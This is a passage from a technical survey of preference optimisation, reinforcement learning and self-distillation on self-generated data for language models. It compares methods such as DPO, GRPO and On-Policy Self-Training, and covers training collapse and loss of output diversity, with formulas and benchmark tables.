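DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news, but GRPO scored lower on Reddit posts. The gap between domains was therefore only 3.8 points for GRPO, compared with 31.8 for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from these gaps that DPO specialises too much in its training domain and that GRPO avoids this, but GRPO's smaller gap doesn't show better transfer in absolute terms.

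Pseudo-labelling raised the news scores much more than any change of loss function did. Plain SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's summaries did best, and DPO did worst of the four methods in the table. Most of the benefit came from examples in the right domain. When the large model summarised Reddit posts instead, DPO reached only 62.9 on news. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data worked about as well as all of it.

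On safety, SFT on pseudo-labelled data brought OLMo-3-7B's score on requests about violence to 95.6%, but DPO then lowered it to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. The cooking questions were less informative because scores differed little between domains.

Pseudo-labelling produced gains but also reduced output diversity. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference.

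| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| pseudo-labelled news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Many of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed a template that began with "The article discusses" and ended with what the article recommends. The full pattern appeared in about 10% of its summaries, nearly the same rate as for the larger model, but in only about 0.2% of human summaries. SFT reduced variety as much as DPO, KTO and ORPO did, so the cause seems to be the uniform data rather than any preference objective. PPO and GRPO preserved more variety here, but PPO had the least variety of any method when trained on Reddit.

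### Whether any ranking survives

The studies differ in who wrote the answers as well as in the losses they compare.

| Study | Compared | Source of answers | Source of labels | Out-of-domain tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahlou and colleagues | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO | human steps and corrupted copies | the corruption itself | only for DPO |
| Meng and colleagues | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and four others | model in training, or UltraFeedback | PairRM or ArmoRM; GPT-4 for UltraFeedback | yes, including GSM8K |
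| Shen and colleagues | DPO with and without SFT, SimPO, AIPO with and without SFT | model in training | PairRM | none |
| Sivapiran and Uddin | DPO, BoNBoN | model in training | running the code | none |
| Karouzos and colleagues | SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO, GRPO | existing datasets or a 70B model; own answers for PPO and GRPO | people, or an assumption that the 70B model is better | yes |

No complete ranking of the algorithms holds across these comparisons. The most consistent result is that DPO beats IPO, KTO and ORPO on tasks like those in the training data. It did this on GSM8K in *PORT* and in every length-controlled comparison in *SimPO*, with different models and sources of pairs. But the order changed when the test was GSM8K instead of conversation, and again when a stronger model supplied the chosen answers.

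SimPO consistently outperformed DPO in the paper that introduced it, but those experiments had only one round. Over repeated rounds, SimPO's higher scores came with much longer answers, and no study in the table tested whether it still outperforms DPO over repeated rounds on tasks other than conversation. Neither DPO nor BoNBoN clearly outperformed the other.

Better labels, more relevant examples and a different starting model often changed results more than a new loss did. Developers of self-improvement loops would therefore probably gain more from improving the pairs first. They would then need to compare losses again on the improved pairs, tuning each loss equally.

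## Reinforcement learning and self-distillation on self-generated data

The preference losses in the previous section usually use pairs that a program selects before each round of training. Reinforcement learning instead samples and scores new answers throughout training. This keeps the data on-policy, but a harmful update also affects the answers the model learns from next.

### REINFORCE and GRPO

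In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the model writes an answer $y$ to an instruction $x$ and receives a reward $r$. The update moves the weights along

$$r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, correct answers become more likely. Wrong answers cause no update and lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to 1.

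GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with others to the same instruction. If the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the score of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and $A_i$ replaces $r$ in the update. In the library problem from earlier, three of the four attempts reached 107 and one reached 77. With the true answer as the verifier, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each 107 solution therefore scores 0.58 and the 77 solution −1.73. If only one attempt had been right, it would have scored 1.73 and the others −0.58, so GRPO gives a rare success more weight. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and usually adds a KL penalty.

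The formula has two weaknesses. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Every token in an answer also gets the same score, so GRPO discourages the correct step 140 − 48 = 92 in the solution that gave 77 as strongly as the mistaken subtraction after it.

### A rise and collapse with correct rewards

Performance can collapse during training even when the verifier is reliable. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with REINFORCE on programming tasks, with a reward of 1 for each program that passed its tests. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. People had supplied the tasks and tests, and the model generated only the solutions, so neither self-written instructions nor self-made labels can explain the fall. The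 kind of task also stayed the same throughout the run. Lin's explanation is that the model first became better at using its existing skills, then over-specialised in a few patterns that had earned rewards.

For the main comparison, Lin chained ten "campaigns" of 20 steps, each starting from a model produced by the one before. In the early-stopping version, a program ended each campaign about three steps after the point where the previous campaign had peaked, and passed the best model to the next campaign instead of the last one.

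| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

GRPO and early stopping each nearly doubled REINFORCE's final score, but combining them gave no further gain. In one of the three runs that combined them, the score was still about 33% after the ninth campaign, then fell to zero in the tenth. Within a campaign, GRPO's score still fell by an average of 17 points from peak to end, compared with 18 for REINFORCE. Lin concludes that GRPO's advantage came from passing on better models between campaigns. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, the advantage was much smaller, with scores of 6.8% for GRPO and 4.9% for REINFORCE.

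A KL penalty didn't help. In a separate test with 50-step campaigns, REINFORCE ended three successive campaigns at 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with one. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each campaign to the damaged model left by the previous one. That can't fully explain the result, because the first campaign started from an undamaged model and still ended at 7%.

Some of these swings are probably measurement noise. Lin restarted training for 20 steps from two checkpoints of the long run, and pass@1 ended at 81% from step 50 and 0% from step 150. But average pass@1 over the 20 steps was 27% and 24% respectively, so a single step's reading can be very misleading. The highest of 20 noisy readings will also tend to exceed the last one even if the model hasn't changed. The comparison of final scores is more reliable because it uses several runs and the same point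 in each.

It is also unclear whether training made the model worse. On one set of held-out Python problems, the untrained model solved 25.0% and models trained for five REINFORCE campaigns solved 12.3%. On a second set, models with the same training solved 41.5%, but Lin gives no score there for the untrained 7B model.

The transfer tests also lack scores for the untrained model, so they can't show whether training helped or harmed performance in C++. After three REINFORCE campaigns, the models solved 45.6% of the second set of Python problems and 17.8% of a set of C++ problems. After five, they solved 41.5% and 16.0%. Models trained with CARE, a controller that adjusts or rejects training plans between campaigns, solved fewer of the Python problems after three campaigns (32.1%) but more of the C++ problems (24.3%), so higher Python scores did not bring higher C++ scores. Every model scored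 about zero on Python problems written in languages other than English, so that test couldn't detect transfer.

### Majority vote as the reward

A training loop without an answer key can use a majority vote as the reward. *TTRL* (2025) introduced this form of reinforcement learning, in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. The trained model could exceed the original model's majority-vote accuracy. But if three attempts at the library problem had given 77 and one had given the correct answer, 107, GRPO would have scored the correct attempt at −1.73.

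*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives what happens when such updates repeat. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, three such updates raise the probability of a majority answer from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not the answer is correct. Real updates are smaller but move the probability in the same direction, so this is another form of sharpening.

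In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority-vote rewards at first worked as well as rewards based on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell. Even with the most stable combination tested of sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards based on the model's confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding high-probability answers made answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty per token encouraged repetition.

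The researchers also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. Yet training on any one of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers led the model to solve two other problems it had been getting wrong. Wrong labels can therefore help if training makes the model more decisive on problems where its preferences are right.

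Sampling more answers makes a majority vote more stable, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model generally can't detect such mistakes without outside information.

### Three regimes of exploration

One way to resist collapse is exploration, meaning an addition to the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong it must be. Their simplest model has one problem with $n$ possible answers, and the reward for answer $i$ is the chance $p_i$ that another sample agrees. An exploration term of strength $c$ pulls the probabilities towards equality. If $z_i$ is the model's internal score for answer $i$, from which its probability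 is computed, training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big)$$

The first term raises common answers and the second raises rare ones. Suppose that one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Apart from the case where all answers are equally likely, the two terms balance when

$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

Since $M(1-M)$ can't exceed ¼, no such balance exists if $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$. Equal probabilities, in turn, are stable only if $c$ is above $1/n$. With ten possible answers, these two boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28, and they separate three regimes:

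- Below 0.10, one answer takes over, almost always the one that was most likely at the start.
- Between 0.10 and 0.28, the outcome depends on the start. With $c$ at 0.2, an answer that starts at 20% loses its lead, while one that starts at 40% grows to about 76%.
- Above 0.28, all ten answers end up equally likely.

The majority-vote reward has the same three regimes but different boundaries. Hwang and Hwang put them at 0.36 and 0.77 for ten answers and groups of 16 attempts. These values are for a model that starts with one leading answer, and they apply before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

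A more practical way to encourage exploration is to give rare answers a bonus. If an answer appears $N$ times in a group of $G$, its bonus is $-c\log(N/G)$. If seven attempts in a group of eight agree, each of the seven gets a reward of 1 and a bonus of $c\log(8/7)$, while the eighth gets no reward and a bonus of $c\log 8$. The eighth scores higher if $c\log 7$ is greater than 1, so $c$ must exceed 0.51. If the bonus is added only after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.33 here, the majority's lead in reward grows from 1 to about 3 and $c$ must exceed 1.55. For a model that has not yet collapsed, the threshold is slightly lower, about 1.4.

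Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of the model's answers were the same. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that did not start near collapse collapsed within 200 steps. With $c$ at 0.6, adding a bonus before the division cut this share to 2% or less, while adding the same bonus afterwards left it at 62% to 77%.

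The bonus prevented collapse but reduced the gain in pass@1, which rose from 35.4% before training to 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. When a separate reward model chose among 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, both below the untrained model's 60.3%. Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep a correct answer available, but it can't make that answer overtake a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove this for their single-problem model, which ignores how problems affect each other through shared weights.

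### On-policy self-distillation

Self-distillation addresses another weakness of GRPO, the single score for a whole answer. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced an on-policy version that uses two copies of one model:

1. The student receives only the question and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher receives the question and a worked solution. It writes nothing, but computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in the student's attempt.
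3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

If $s$ is the worked solution and $y$ the student's attempt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,s,y^{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y^{<t})\big)$$

In the library problem, suppose that the student has correctly found that 92 books remain and must now add or subtract the 15 returned books. It gives the plus sign a probability of 0.60 and the minus sign 0.40. The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The KL term at this point is

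$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.60}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.40}\approx0.33$$

and the update makes the plus sign more likely. On the earlier steps, where the two copies agree, the loss is close to zero. The correction therefore applies mainly to the mistake, even if every attempt in a group is wrong and GRPO would learn nothing.

Zhao and colleagues compared the method with SFT and GRPO on Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

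| Model | Initial | SFT | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation clearly beat GRPO only with the smallest model. With the other two, its lead was less than a point and depended on choosing its best checkpoint. It generated far less text, with one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight of up to 16,000. But Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, cite a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which each self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds and each GRPO step took 11.2. They also warn against trusting small gains on tests as short as AIME.

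The worked solutions in this experiment came from a stronger model, so the gains don't show what a model can learn from its own data. Later methods don't use a stronger model. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026), the teacher's prompt contains one of the model's own attempts that reached the majority answer, and the student trains on attempts that disagreed with it. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* does much the same with all attempts, and notes that a confident but wrong majority makes the teacher steer the student in the wrong direction. Both methods still need an existing set of questions.

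### Why self-distillation can reduce variety

When the worked solution is one of the model's own correct attempts, self-distillation favours the methods that the model already uses most. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the model that this training would ideally produce. Without a KL penalty, it is

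$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,d)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and $d$ a randomly chosen correct attempt. The exponent measures how much more likely $y$ becomes when the prompt contains such an attempt.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 10%. Three-quarters of the worked solutions will then use A. If each one doubles the probability of its own method and halves that of the other, the ideal result of self-distillation would make A six times as likely as B, instead of three. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness rewards both methods equally, so its ideal result would keep the ratio at three to one. In practice GRPO can also reduce variety, but self-distillation adds another cause.

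Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which several chains of named objects, some shorter than others, lead to a target. On larger graphs, self-distillation had the highest pass@1, but extra attempts solved few additional problems. The self-distilled model failed completely on graphs with some routes cut, because it had learned only the easy routes. On science questions, self-distillation again had higher pass@1 than GRPO and gained less from extra attempts. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) similarly found that Qwen3-4B's answers were generally less varied after self-distillation than after GRPO. They became more varied when the researchers excluded the correct opening of an attempt from training.

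### On-Policy Self-Training

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, combined self-distillation with questions that the model writes itself. The only seeds are topic names, such as "college mathematics" or "rate, time, and distance word problems". Each round has four steps:

1. A copy of the model writes a question on one of the topics, with its reasoning and a proposed answer.
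2. The copy solves the question again without its earlier reasoning, and then solves a reworded version. The first filter drops the question unless both answers match the proposed one.
3. The student answers the question several times. The second filter drops it if every attempt gives the proposed answer, because the student has little left to learn from it.
4. The student trains by self-distillation, with the self-written reasoning and answer in the teacher's prompt. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

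The filters check for consistency rather than correctness, so an error that the model makes every time can pass the first filter. The topics and prompts also contain some information about the tests, because the researchers took topics from the benchmarks' subject areas where they could, and the prompts specify the benchmarks' format, such as four answer choices.

The main experiments used two of Google's Gemma 4 models, with about 2 and 4 billion parameters. All three methods used the same self-generated data. SFT trained the models to imitate the proposed answers, GRPO rewarded agreement with them, and self-distillation used them only in the teacher's prompt. The table shows average gains in points on MMLU, GPQA and HellaSwag, and also on GSM8K only when the models could "think", or reason in writing before answering.

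| Model | SFT | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, with thinking | +1.9 | +1.7 | +4.6 |
| 2B, without thinking | +1.7 | +1.0 | +7.3 |
| 4B, with thinking | +0.9 | 0.0 | +4.7 |
| 4B, without thinking | +4.8 | +1.2 | +6.1 |

Self-distillation had the highest average in all four comparisons. With thinking, it raised the 2B model's GSM8K score from 72.7% to 80.9%, compared with 75.4% for SFT and 75.0% for GRPO. The 2B results were stable over three runs. Qwen3-4B-Base, from a different model family, gained 6.0 points on average. A version for images, which used unlabelled photographs as an outside source, raised the 2B model's score on questions about pictures from 49.1% to 56.0%.

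The researchers trained a separate model for each benchmark, so these averages don't show that any single model improved on all of them. They also tested the averaged teacher rather than the student. On MMLU without thinking, the teacher scored 1.8 points higher than the student, so averaging may account for part of self-distillation's lead over SFT and GRPO.

The researchers also compared On-Policy Self-Training with methods that use different data. For the 2B model with thinking, their version of R-Zero, which also writes its own problems, gained 3.2 points. Self-distillation with human-curated questions and solutions gained 4.4, about the same as On-Policy Self-Training, but did better on GSM8K, at 85.3%.

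Both filters helped. On MMLU without thinking, the 2B model rose from 37.5% to 42.7% without filters, to 45.4% with the first filter, and to 47.7% with both. The gains took about seven rounds of 285 questions. The score was 46.2% after both 12 and 20 rounds, so performance did not collapse in a long run. Sick and colleagues did not report pass@N scores, so it is unclear whether the answers became less varied.

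### Training with wrong answers

To test how much wrong answers matter, Sick and colleagues switched off both filters and replaced some of the proposed answers with wrong ones. They ran the test on MMLU, using the 2B model with thinking turned off.

| Share of answers replaced | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

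With 75% of the answers replaced, SFT lost 5.7 points and ended below the untrained model's 37.5%, while self-distillation lost 1.9 points and stayed above it. SFT trains the model to reproduce a wrong answer, but a self-distillation teacher with that answer in its prompt can still give more probability to plausible reasoning.

The model may have learned little from the mostly wrong answers. In another test, self-distillation without any reasoning or answer in the teacher's prompt reached 40.6%, almost the same as with 75% wrong answers, so the remaining gain may come from training towards an averaged copy of the model. The test also didn't include GRPO. Deliberately inserted errors may mislead the model less than its own errors, which it already treats as correct.

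### Mixing topics

Sick and colleagues then trained the 2B model on topics from several benchmarks at once and tested it out of domain on MATH-500, GPQA, ARC-Challenge and Winogrande. The table shows changes in points from the untrained model.

| Topics used for training | Average of MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of four out-of-domain tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and GSM8K | +6.4 | +7.6 | +3.9 |
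| HellaSwag and GSM8K | +5.1 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| MMLU and HellaSwag | +5.9 | −8.5 | +0.2 |
| all three | +7.6 | −4.9 | +0.8 |

Using topics from MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag together gave the largest gain on those three benchmarks, but not the best transfer to others. Adding the HellaSwag topics to the other two sets turned a gain of 7.6 points on MATH-500 into a loss of 4.9. The difference is about 62 problems, too many to attribute to the choice of test questions. Adding datasets therefore does not always broaden transfer, and which datasets a loop combines can matter more than how many it uses.

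The loss was also specific to mathematics. With all three sets of topics, scores rose on the other three out-of-domain tests, including a gain of 6.2 points on ARC-Challenge, the largest for any mixture. An average over out-of-domain tests can therefore hide a serious loss on one of them.

It isn't clear why HellaSwag topics were associated with worse results on MATH-500. HellaSwag questions involve choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and practising them may make a model calculate less carefully. Adding a third set of topics may also have left fewer questions on the other two. The researchers repeated their main experiment with different random seeds but report no repeats for the mixtures, so the exact changes are uncertain. They also give no out-of-domain scores for models trained on a single set of topics, so it isn't known, for example, whether GSM8K topics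 alone would have raised the MATH-500 score as much as the combination with MMLU did.
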